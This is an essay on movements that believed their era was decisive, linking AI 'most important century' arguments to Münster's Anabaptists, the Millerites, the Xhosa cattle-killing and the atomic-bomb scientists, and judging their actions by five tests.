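# Movements that believed their era was decisive, and how their actions turned out

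## What it means to call an era decisive, and how to judge actions taken on that belief

Many of the people who build, study or fund artificial intelligence (AI) think this could be the most important century in human history, because choices about AI may determine everything that comes after. This is a decisive-era belief, meaning a belief that what people do in their own time will shape the long-run future far more than what people do at other times. People have held such beliefs before. Some expected God to end the world within months, and some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb concluded that nations had a few years to unite or perish. What these people did and how it turned out are the closest thing we have to evidence about how to act on the belief today.

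### The claim about this century

The best-known statement of the AI version comes from a series of blog posts written in 2021 by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He summarises them in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. He argued that for most of history more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources, so growth kept speeding up. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra wealth went mainly into making people richer instead of more numerous. An AI system able to do the work of scientists and engineers would restore the loop, with machines taking the place of extra people. Technology that most people would expect to be centuries or millennia away could then arrive within decades, including the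 means for a civilisation to spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time. In the closing post, *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky put the chance of AI on this scale at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky uses "important" to mean that large events are coming and that people alive now can affect huge numbers of future people, if they can work out which actions help. He calls that condition a big "if".

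The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries would be humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". If people got through it, their descendants could spread to other planets, and no single disaster could then kill them all. Parfit stated this claim in his books without arguing for it. William MacAskill gave it a definition precise enough to dispute in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

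MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that no other time is as influential as now.

The definition leaves investment out because MacAskill wants to use it to decide between spending and investing. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. So on the simplest reckoning, someone who cares about all generations equally should spend a pound today only if it does over 17,000 times as much good now as a pound would do in two centuries. The threshold is much lower if what counts is one's share of the world's wealth, which grows only about sevenfold if returns run one percentage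 point ahead of economic growth. It also falls because heirs may lose the money or spend it badly, and because a large fortune does less good per pound than a small one. Even after these adjustments, a pound would probably still have to do more good now than later to justify spending it today, and that is true only at unusual times.

Judging the past by this definition requires considering both the good people could have done, whether or not they did it, and what they could have known. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who foresaw what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics, but didn't. That person counts as highly influential despite changing nothing. A hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future but no means of knowing it lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time, but not an influential one. People can also be right that their era is pivotal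 but understand it so poorly that they would do better to leave their money to somebody wiser. In MacAskill's example, if I have a 60% chance of using a sum well and you have an 80% chance, I should give it to you.

In 2020 he thought the hinge claim was probably false. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had come to think it much more likely. He now works on preparing for advanced AI.

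### What follows from believing it

In ordinary times, a sensible person keeps some savings and a career to go back to. Someone who thinks the next ten years will settle everything has much less reason to. Personal sacrifices that would look absurd for a modest gain start to look reasonable, and so do risks, including risks to other people. The effect on risk-taking is the most serious, because the belief can make a dangerous act seem like the lesser danger.

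The belief also makes people act hastily. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who urged its ruler to crush the rival feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

The philosopher Peter Singer (2021) objected in *The Hinge of History* that people who view everything in terms of extinction risk can treat present problems as almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. In the full essay, republished by Common Dreams (2021), he notes that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis used the thousand-year Reich to justify theirs. Singer does not suggest that anyone who now believes our era is decisive would condone atrocities, but he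 adds that Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise its people in his name. His argument has no bearing on whether the belief is true, but it is a good reason to examine what people do because of the belief and whom their actions harm.

People who believe their era is decisive can still favour opposite actions. Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes, describes two camps that share the belief. People in the "caution" camp think the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast, so they want to slow down and get rival powers to cooperate. People in the "competition" camp think it matters most who builds it first, so they want the right country or company to hurry. Each side can regard the other's programme as harmful. Karnofsky takes both views seriously but fears that competition will win too many converts, partly because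 it is lucrative and exciting.

Five years later, the puzzle remains even for people at the centre of the industry. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the leading AI company Anthropic, described rival developers moving extremely fast while commercial and geopolitical contests overshadow the stakes for humanity. He called this "not an ideal situation" and said he was struggling with how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity", the point at which machine-driven progress exceeds anything in human experience.

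### Danger, timing and judgement

When a predicted catastrophe fails to arrive, there are three separate questions to ask: whether the danger was real, whether the believers had the timing right, and whether they acted sensibly on what they knew. People tend to say only that the believers "were wrong," which treats the three questions as one.

People can be right that a threat exists but wrong about when it will arrive. They might expect it twenty years too soon and use up their resources before it comes, or start a twenty-year project with three years left. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the group where MacAskill now works, compares three dates by which AI might take over all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the earliest date is right, the most valuable work includes detailed plans that use existing techniques.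 Outreach to school pupils and support for politicians early in their careers address the same danger, but help mainly if one of the later dates is right.

Whether an action was sensible is a separate question from how it turned out. A reckless bet can win, and a sensible precaution, such as insuring a house, can turn out to be unneeded. MacAskill's definition likewise counts expected good rather than the good that actually followed. This standard is hard to apply to historical cases because we now know how they ended. The relevant evidence is what people wrote before the outcome was known, which can show what evidence the believers had, what their critics told them, and whether they changed course when they learned something new.

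### Five tests

The same five tests can be put to a religious sect, a weapons laboratory or a government department.

1. How far was the danger real? The answer is seldom a plain yes or no, since people often fear a real thing and exaggerate its speed or its reach.
2. Did the action change the outcome? Answering this takes some idea of what would have happened without it.
3. What did the action cost if the belief was false? The bill includes what fell on people who never shared the belief, such as the believers' children or the taxpayers.
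4. Could anyone undo it? An irreversible action is one whose cost nobody can recover if the belief turns out false. A family that moves in with relatives to await the end can move home again, and a family that has given its farm away cannot.
5. Was it useful for anything else? A robust action is one worth having taken whether or not the belief behind it was true.

Singer in effect favors robust actions. He recommends helping people to escape poverty and get an education, which he thinks is about as likely as anything to help if our era is decisive, and which does good in any case. The second claim is hard to dispute, but he gives little support for the first. People who believe the era is decisive will contest it, because if one technology really does decide the future, work aimed squarely at that technology ought to achieve far more than schools do. Choosing the robust action may therefore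 mean giving up whatever the more targeted action would have achieved if the belief was true.

Karnofsky uses a similar phrase, "robustly helpful actions", in a narrower sense. His examples include technical research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The caution camp and many in the competition camp favor this research, so people who believe the era is decisive can support it even if they disagree about what else to do. But it is only partly robust to their being wrong about the era, because it would lose a good part of its value if powerful AI never came.

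The fourth test identifies actions that go badly if the belief is false, but it does not measure the harm of doing too little if the belief is true. That harm can also be irreversible, as extinction would be. So showing that an action was harmful and hard to reverse is not enough to show it was a mistake, unless the danger was also small or the action could not have reduced it.

### When nothing happens

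The second test runs into a special difficulty. Suppose a driver hears a grinding noise, pays a garage to fit new brakes, and then crosses the mountains without incident. If the old brakes had been perfectly sound, the journey would have looked exactly the same. This is the prevention paradox: successful prevention leaves the same visible result as a danger that was never real. (In public health the phrase has another meaning, which comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes him, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.)

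The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a public example in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025). A critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated, since the disaster never came. Tabarrok replied that it never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. He adds that officials get more credit for coping with disasters than for avoiding them, so they plan for coping.

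When a feared disaster doesn't happen, people can credit their precautions even if their fears were groundless. A quiet outcome alone doesn't show whether the danger was real or the precautions helped. If a driver replaces noisy brakes and then crosses the mountains safely, we can check how worn the old pads were and how drivers of the same model fared if they heard the same noise and did nothing. Historians can sometimes do both with a past alarm, by inspecting the hazard directly and comparing places that prepared with places that did not.

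### The cases, and what they cannot prove

Several groups make useful comparisons with the people now worried about AI. The oldest are religious groups that scholars call millenarian movements, which expect an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually through catastrophe followed by a perfect age. The others are the scientists who raced to build the atomic bomb, the scientists who afterwards campaigned for world government, the officials who planned civil defence against nuclear war, and the programmers and managers who prepared computers for the year 2000. Few in that last group thought they were settling the fate of humanity, but they are included because they faced a danger with a fixed date and spent heavily to meet it, which makes timing and cost unusually easy to study.

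These groups are useful to compare because they feared different dangers, from imaginary to real, and responded in different ways, from praying to repairing software. Some believed the end was fated, while others thought they could prevent it. In each case, enough time has passed to see what followed, and enough earlier documents survive to show what people knew beforehand.

These cases are also the ones people remember, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, lists periods that could have struck people at the time as the hinge of history, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. He adds the countless events that seemed momentous but that everyone has since forgotten. A sect whose predicted date passed quietly and whose members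 went back to work had little chance of reaching the history books, as did an official who spotted a hazard early and dealt with it with little effort. Disasters and spectacles are more likely to become famous, so the share of well-known alarms that proved false is a poor guide to the share of all alarms that did.

People today could find no example of a warning of human extinction that came true, however common or rare such dangers are, because nobody would have survived to look for one. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, an online essay, imagines two civilisations, one that watches for asteroids and deflects them and one that ignores them. The careless civilisation has a perfect safety record until an asteroid hits, and then nobody there is left to correct it.

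## Religious movements that expected the end of the world, 1534 to 1857

Three millenarian movements left enough evidence to judge how their actions turned out: one in a German city in 1534, one in the north-eastern United States in 1844, and one among the Xhosa of southern Africa in 1856. Believers in each expected God or their ancestors to remake the world within months. They behaved very differently while they waited, and the number who died also varied enormously.

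### Münster, 1534–35

Anabaptists were Protestants who baptised only people old enough to choose the faith. Sixteenth-century governments regarded this as an attack on the social order and executed many of them. Most Anabaptists refused to fight back. Melchior Hoffman, who spread the movement in the Netherlands and north Germany, taught that Christ was about to return and that Strasbourg would be the New Jerusalem, the holy city of the Book of Revelation. Jan Matthijs, a baker from Haarlem, became the leader of Hoffman's followers and sent out twelve "apostles". According to the Anabaptist Mennonite Network's *The Fall of Münster*, they were so well received in Münster, in north-west Germany, that Matthijs decided the New Jerusalem would be there instead of in Strasbourg.

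The Anabaptists of Münster expected Christ to return at Easter 1534, as the historian Astrid von Schlachta explains in Anabaptist World's *What was the Anabaptist kingdom of Münster, and why is it important*. They took power that February, partly by legal means. GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an article in an online Mennonite encyclopedia, dates the seizure of the city hall to 9 February. Elections that month produced a wholly Anabaptist council, and on 27 February the new rulers expelled everyone who refused baptism. Their preachers announced that God had chosen Münster for his kingdom. Many Dutch Anabaptists, desperate to escape persecution, set out across the Zuiderzee to join them. The authorities stopped most of them and executed many.

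The bishop who ruled the territory, Franz von Waldeck, laid siege to the city. In early April, around Easter, the promised time of Christ's return, Matthijs went outside the walls with a few followers to scatter the besieging army, as Israel scattered its enemies in the Bible, and the soldiers killed him. Christ did not appear, but people went on expecting him. Jan van Leyden, a Dutch tailor, took charge, and some believers reported visions that he was a second King David. He appointed twelve elders, who ruled by the Ten Commandments and used the death penalty freely. He abolished private property, following the example of the first Christians in Jerusalem.

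He also introduced polygamy, against the advice of several of his preachers, and women without husbands had to marry. New Histories (2010), a Sheffield history magazine, notes that hostile writers claimed he took sixteen wives himself. Von Schlachta offers a less lurid explanation. Münster had more women than men, sixteenth-century women rarely stayed single, and scholars believe that many of the couples never slept together.

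After the defenders repelled an assault in August 1534, a follower proclaimed Jan king. He sent out 27 apostles, most of whom were captured and killed. As food ran short, his regime put the old and the sick outside the walls. In June 1535 a resident named Heinrich Gresbeck led the bishop's men in through a gate, and they killed most of the men in the city. The victors later tortured three of the leaders to death and hung their bodies in iron cages on a church tower, where the cages remain.

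Almost everything known about life in the besieged city comes from the regime's enemies. Suderman (2017), in *Sometimes It's the Place*, points out that Gresbeck, who wrote the only first-hand account from inside, was openly hostile to the regime. Suderman adds that the city's Anabaptists defended their beheadings as no worse than what other governments did, which was largely true. This makes the killing easier to understand, but dissenters still suffered, including the men who rose against Jan, whose revolt he brutally put down.

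Anabaptists who had nothing to do with Münster also suffered for it. Officials took the episode as proof that all Anabaptists were secretly rebels, and according to von Schlachta, mentioning the city was still enough to discredit them in the 18th century. In 1612, Westphalia's remaining Anabaptists were known among their neighbours as devout and reliable, but the local bishop was trying to convert them, and harsh measures eventually forced them to emigrate.

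### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer from Low Hampton in New York State, believed for twelve years in a creator but not in the Bible. He returned to Christianity in 1816, and a friend promptly raised the objections Miller himself had once made. Miller resolved to reconcile every apparent contradiction in the Bible or give it up again. In *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845), he describes reading verse by verse for two years, checking each obscure passage against others that used the same words.

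Miller relied most on Daniel 8:14, which says that after 2,300 days the sanctuary will be cleansed. He took the sanctuary to be the earth and the cleansing to be the fire at Christ's return. He read each day as a year because God appoints a day for a year in the books of Numbers and Ezekiel. Leading Protestant commentators used the same rule, and it seemed to have worked before, since Daniel's seventy weeks, or 490 days, matched the 490 years Miller counted to the coming of the Messiah. He started both counts in 457 BC, the date of a Persian order to rebuild Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave 1843, and he reached the same year using other prophetic periods.

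| Period | Length in years | Starting point | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 days | 2,300 | Order to rebuild Jerusalem, 457 BC | 1843 |
| "Seven times" of foreign rule over the Jews | 7 × 360 = 2,520 | Captivity of King Manasseh, 677 BC | 1843 |
| 1,335 days | 1,335 | Start of papal supremacy, AD 508 | 1843 |

The agreement impressed Miller, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. He took his dates from respected chronologies, but he could choose the event that started each count from many centuries of events. His sums are also slightly off. There is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so the first two periods really end in 1844, while the third still ends in 1843. A one-year difference hardly troubled Miller, who had said only "about" 1843. Others reached similar conclusions, and the historian Clyde Hewitt counted at least fifty other interpreters in Europe and America who expected Christ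 to return between 1843 and 1847.

Miller reached his result in 1818 but spent years looking for objections, because he feared misleading people. He first lectured in public in 1831. He might have stayed a rural preacher if he had not met Joshua Himes, a Boston pastor with a gift for publicity, in 1839. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* describes how Himes launched newspapers in Boston and New York and issued a steady stream of books and pamphlets. The movement also held camp meetings, large outdoor gatherings that revival preachers had made popular.

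Pressed for a more exact date, Miller said that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. When that period ended, his followers found biblical grounds for a "tarrying time", a delay to test their faith. In August 1844 a preacher named Samuel Snow persuaded most of them that the delay would end on the tenth day of the seventh month of the Jewish year, which he placed on 22 October. Miller was late to accept this date, but Christianity Today's *American Adventism* (1999) records that he wrote, "I see a glory in the seventh month."

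Miller and James White, who later helped found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, both put the number of believers at about 50,000. EGW Writings, an online library of Adventist texts, calls this figure generally accepted but vague. American Heritage's figure of "hundreds of thousands" is far higher.

In the last weeks, shopkeepers closed their stores, and teachers and magistrates resigned. Farmers left apples on the trees and potatoes in the ground, and many people gave away their goods, according to *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers*, by the Adventist historian LeRoy Froom (on EGW Writings). An Adventist tradition holds that the potatoes left in the ground survived. Rot attacked the potato crop that autumn or winter, and by spring seed potatoes were selling for as much as $5 a bushel, according to *The Potato Patch Preaches* (also on EGW Writings). In another account on the same site, a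 farmer's son remembers digging twelve acres of sound potatoes after the ground had thawed. They sold at $4.50 a bushel and paid off the family's mortgage. Pious writers handed this story down as proof of God's favour, so it doesn't show how the average farmer fared.

The most famous story about the Millerites, that they waited for the end of the world in graveyards wearing white "ascension robes", is probably false. *The Historians and the Millerites* (Land, 1994) traces how it spread. Clara Endicott Sears included it in a popular history in 1924, drawing partly on second-hand memories, and American textbooks repeated her account for decades. Francis Nichol, an Adventist editor, examined the accusations against the Millerites in 1944 and found that the tales of robes and insanity rested on rumour. Nichol was openly defending his church's ancestors, and a later historian accused him of sometimes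 misreading evidence on purpose. But he persuaded Whitney Cross, a leading historian of American revivals, and a later study by Ronald and Janet Numbers found the Millerites no more prone to mental illness than their neighbours. There is better evidence that Millerites abandoned their crops, because Adventist writers also report it, despite having reason to protect the movement's reputation.

Academic historians have since warned against portraying the Millerites as too normal. In 1993 George Knight, himself an Adventist, stressed their growing radicalism. One sign was their break with other Christians. In the summer of 1843 the preacher Charles Fitch told believers that Protestant churches were as corrupt as they thought the Catholic Church was, and that only those who left would be saved. Most left within months. Taylor argues in *The Origins of Millerite Separatism* that ordinary believers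 had been meeting separately well before that, and that Miller, writing to defend his honour after his prediction failed, overstated how far hostile churches had driven them out.

Believers called 22 October the Great Disappointment. Most of Miller's followers lost faith in his teaching, and many became bitter towards him. He died in 1849.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

By 1856 the Xhosa, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. Britain had annexed about half their land in 1847, and its troops had burned crops and seized cattle in the war of 1850–53. The new governor of the Cape Colony, Sir George Grey, was placing British magistrates over the chiefs. The Xhosa were also losing cattle to lungsickness, an incurable disease that had arrived in 1853 with a shipload of Dutch bulls. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*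 (Peires, 1987) reports that one chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Infected animals could look healthy for many months, so an owner who had isolated his herd might still lose all of it.

In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said that two men who had died long ago had told her witchcraft had defiled the people's cattle. If the people killed them all, the men said, the whole nation would rise from the dead and healthy cattle would replace the sick ones. The people were also to stop planting, and to dig new grain pits and build new cattle folds for the abundance to come.

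Peires argues that this seemed reasonable to people at the time. The Xhosa already sacrificed cattle to appease the spirits after a misfortune, and they thought of the dead as still present. Missionaries had introduced the idea of a general resurrection. Many owners were already slaughtering cattle before lungsickness could kill them, because nobody could eat the meat of an infected animal. News of British setbacks in the Crimean War had also raised political hopes, leading some prophets to promise that the Russians were coming to drive out the settlers.

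The Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported the prophecy, and Nongqawuse set the resurrection for mid-August. When nothing happened, Sarhili said that people had been selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Believers then refused to sell live cattle even at a good price, so obedience cost them more after the first failure. Four more dates failed, the last in May 1857. Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza blamed the people who had kept their herds, saying the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead. Believers could explain each failure this way as long as anyone still kept cattle.

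Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, explains that believers called themselves "soft", meaning ready to put the common good before their own, and called unbelievers "hard", which also meant stingy. Believers thought that a man who spared his cattle was keeping the whole nation from salvation, and some tried to kill unbelievers' herds and destroy their gardens.

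Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. These figures are rough. The number of cattle comes from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, and the number of deaths from a newspaper and a bishop, though Peires says his own estimates agree. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and also 40,000 deaths. Peires also says that about 85% of Xhosa men took part. He calculated this from the fall in the male population of seven chiefdoms during 1857, assuming that most of those who left were believers. He chose the seven worst-affected chiefdoms, so the share among all Xhosa men may well have been lower.

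Historians argue more about the causes of the cattle killing than about the numbers. Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had plotted to start a war, and many Xhosa have believed that Grey tricked their ancestors. Peires rejects both explanations. According to eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, J. J. Klaas holds that the main purpose of the killing was to stop the cattle disease. Nicholas (2025), in *Nongqawuse was not the primary cause of the 1856 Cattle Killing*, objects to making her a scapegoat.

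Peires's own evidence partly supports Klaas. The herds of one chief, Anta, never caught lungsickness, and his was the only chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. Another chief, Feni, resisted until the disease reached his cattle in April 1857. He then began killing them, although several of the promised dates had already passed without result. But the Mfengu, allies of the colony who lived among or near the Xhosa, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to slaughter. Disease control also would not explain why people destroyed their grain or stopped planting.

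The Cape government gained more from the disaster than anyone. It gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers or to its African clients. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered to work in the colony. Bouch's *The Mfengu revisited* summarises the historian Lewis's argument that people without food had no choice but to accept wage labour, colonial administrators and taxes payable only in cash. Grey had wanted much of this before the cattle-killing began, and he could benefit from the famine without having caused it.

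### What hopeful believers built

After October 1844 a small group of Millerites in New England decided, though no one could verify it, that the date had been correct but the event had taken place in heaven, where Christ had begun to cleanse a sanctuary. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group and organised formally in 1863. Its members still believed that Christ would return soon, but the church no longer set a date. It opened a health institute in Battle Creek, Michigan, in 1866 and a college there in 1874, and it now runs schools, universities and hospitals in many countries.

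These particular institutions would probably not exist without Miller's failed prediction, which brought their founders together. The Adventists' expectation of the end also gave them a reason to work hard at teaching and healing. But Catholics and Methodists founded colleges and hospitals in the same century without that expectation, and patients' recovery did not depend on the founders' interpretation of the Book of Daniel.

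As Taylor explains, Miller thought only Christ's return could start the millennium, the thousand years of peace that the Bible promises. Most American Protestants of his day thought human effort would help bring it about. On this view, slavery and drunkenness stood in the way of God's kingdom, and many of them joined the campaigns for abolition and temperance.

Some Millerites had been reformers. Joseph Bates, who helped to found the Seventh-day Adventists, was a moral reformer before he joined the movement. Some historians suggest that Miller's message appealed to reformers because the return of Christ would achieve every reform at once. But someone who expected Christ to return within months had little reason to spend years trying to change a law.

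Millennial hope made many abolitionists more confident and more impatient, but the case against slavery did not depend on it. Quakers condemned slavery as a wrong in itself, and enslaved people needed no theology to fight it. Some southern Protestants also looked forward to the millennium but defended slavery. Temperance, too, had independent support, from doctors and from women whose husbands drank. Its greatest victory was national Prohibition in 1920, which Americans came to regret and repealed in 1933.

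### Applying the five tests

All the predicted dates passed without the world ending, but the troubles behind the prophecies were sometimes real. Dutch Anabaptists faced execution, and the Xhosa were losing their herds and their country. The Millerites, who did the least harm of the three, faced nothing comparable. The historian Michael Barkun found that they were mostly middle-class people from economically developed areas. The two more desperate groups had better grounds for fear, which may be why they were more willing to accept a remedy that required giving up everything.

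In Münster and among the Xhosa, believers' actions brought on much of what they feared. The bishop might have suppressed Münster's Protestants anyway, and according to the GAMEO article, the city would probably have ended up Catholic in either case. But the Anabaptist regime gave him a reason to kill its members and gave other rulers an excuse to persecute peaceful Anabaptists. Grey would surely have kept trying to take Xhosa land and break the chiefs' power, but without the famine he would have faced people who could feed themselves and who had been fighting the colony for generations.

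The movements also harmed people who had never agreed to the risk. The Anabaptists drove unbelievers out of their homes in February, and Xhosa children starved because of what their parents believed. A Millerite could ruin his own family by giving away his property, but the movement had no power over its neighbours, who could mock it and go on farming.

The Millerites could also reverse much of what they had done. On 23 October a merchant could reopen his shop, and a farmer might still save some of his potatoes. Those who had given everything away were worse off, but they lived among people with food to sell and work to offer. A Xhosa family that had killed its breeding cows and destroyed its seed corn could not start again, even if it had stopped believing Nongqawuse.

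They could have done less. Early on, a colonial official reported that Sarhili was keeping his corn and seemed to be killing only cattle from infected herds. That was a defensible precaution for an owner who expected to lose the animals anyway, and it would have left him with food if the prophecy was false. The catastrophe came when people also killed the healthy cattle and destroyed the grain.

The hospitals, the schools and the campaign against slavery did good even though the millennium never came. The people behind them had either stopped naming a date for it or never named one, so they could begin work that would take decades. Building for the future was not enough by itself to do good, however. The Xhosa believers dug new grain pits and put up new cattle folds, and Phatho's men bought new spades and hoes. These would have been useful the next year if they had kept the cattle and the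 seed.

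## Scientists who raced to build the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

In the 1930s a few physicists came to believe that a weapon nobody had yet invented could decide a world war. Unlike the believers in Münster, they could test their idea in a laboratory, and it was correct. They also came to believe, mistakenly, that Germany was racing them to build the weapon.

### What Szilard saw

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist of Jewish descent, left Berlin by train on 30 March 1933. According to The New York Review of Books, he read the next day that Nazi guards had begun searching passengers on the same train, and from then on he kept two suitcases packed. He moved to London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction there that autumn.

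A neutron is a particle with no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel it. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, which would set off four, then eight. After 80 doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in a bomb, the number of reactions passes a million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

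Szilard did not know which element would do this. He patented the idea anyway in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable, and they were right about the form he proposed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* and says nobody in 1934 had good reason to think the idea would work.

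That changed in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found evidence that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, needed to know whether fission also released neutrons. By mid-March 1939, he and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found that each fission released about two.

Fission was a German discovery, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and Hitler had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. If one bomb could destroy a city, then a country that alone had such bombs could force its enemies to surrender even if it was otherwise losing the war, and even a short lead might be enough.

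Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought a bomb was unlikely to be built for many years, if ever. Weart points out that they were right about the only bomb anyone then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. The bombs that worked used either uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, or plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. Szilard had no better evidence than Fermi, but he thought caution meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions, while Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility.

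### Keeping results from Germany

In February 1939 Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team, that physicists might need to stop publishing on neutrons from fission. He promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

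Szilard and his friends then proposed a formal scheme. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would withhold them from print. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to follow the majority. British physicists promised support, and Bohr went along, though he doubted it could work.

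Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to it. His team also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more credible. His team soon published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction.

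In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety group, Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts. She concluded that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Germany did assemble a group of uranium researchers in April 1939, but its work never became a weapons programme.

Physicists in the United States largely stopped publishing in 1940. One result they withheld was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in the spring of 1940, that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and a reactor needs one to make plutonium from natural uranium. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, a rare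 form of water whose only large-scale producer was a plant in occupied Norway.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-analysed the wartime measurements and found that German graphite was too impure for a reactor. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the graphite that completed Fermi's first reactor. The Americans owed that purity largely to an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Before they found it, one manufacturer had told Szilard that removing the boron would take more research than it was willing to do. Many popular histories instead say that Germany failed to build a reactor because Bothe blundered. If they were right, Fermi's unpublished result might have corrected him, and keeping it secret would have been a major success.

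Germany also learned without American help that impurities in its graphite were a problem. In April 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported that the graphite Bothe had used contained boron. The German Army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

One important result did get out in June 1940, when two Californian physicists published evidence that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium. German scientists read the paper and saw that the element might make an explosive. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) found in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that this led to no experimental work before 1942. If the Germans made so little use of this result, keeping others secret probably mattered less than Szilard hoped.

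Grace similarly concludes that the secrecy probably slowed Germany in expectation, but that Germany was far behind for other reasons. Because of the prevention paradox, Hitler's lack of a bomb doesn't by itself show that the secrecy worked. Secrecy was still a good precaution, because delaying a paper loses its authors some credit and slows science a little, but a journal can print it later if the fear proves groundless.

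### The race

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might produce a new kind of bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which paid for modest experiments. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter probably made no difference to when the bomb arrived, because by 1941 the Americans thought bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort. Popular accounts still treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

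In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could work. Their memorandum also warned that Germany might be developing one. A British committee took up the idea and reported in 1941 that the United States could build such a bomb. The chairman of the American committee did not pass the report on, so a British visitor took the case directly to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. By late 1942 Bush had a full production programme. He expected it to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion.

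Germany had no comparable project. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. Popp and colleagues put the entire wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. No German physicist produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a serious bomb proposal to consider. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, an American intelligence mission seized papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

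In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, uses the atomic scientists' history to warn people in AI against racing a rival who may not be competing. In his view, the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. He suggests that governments might have found it easier to agree on limits if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

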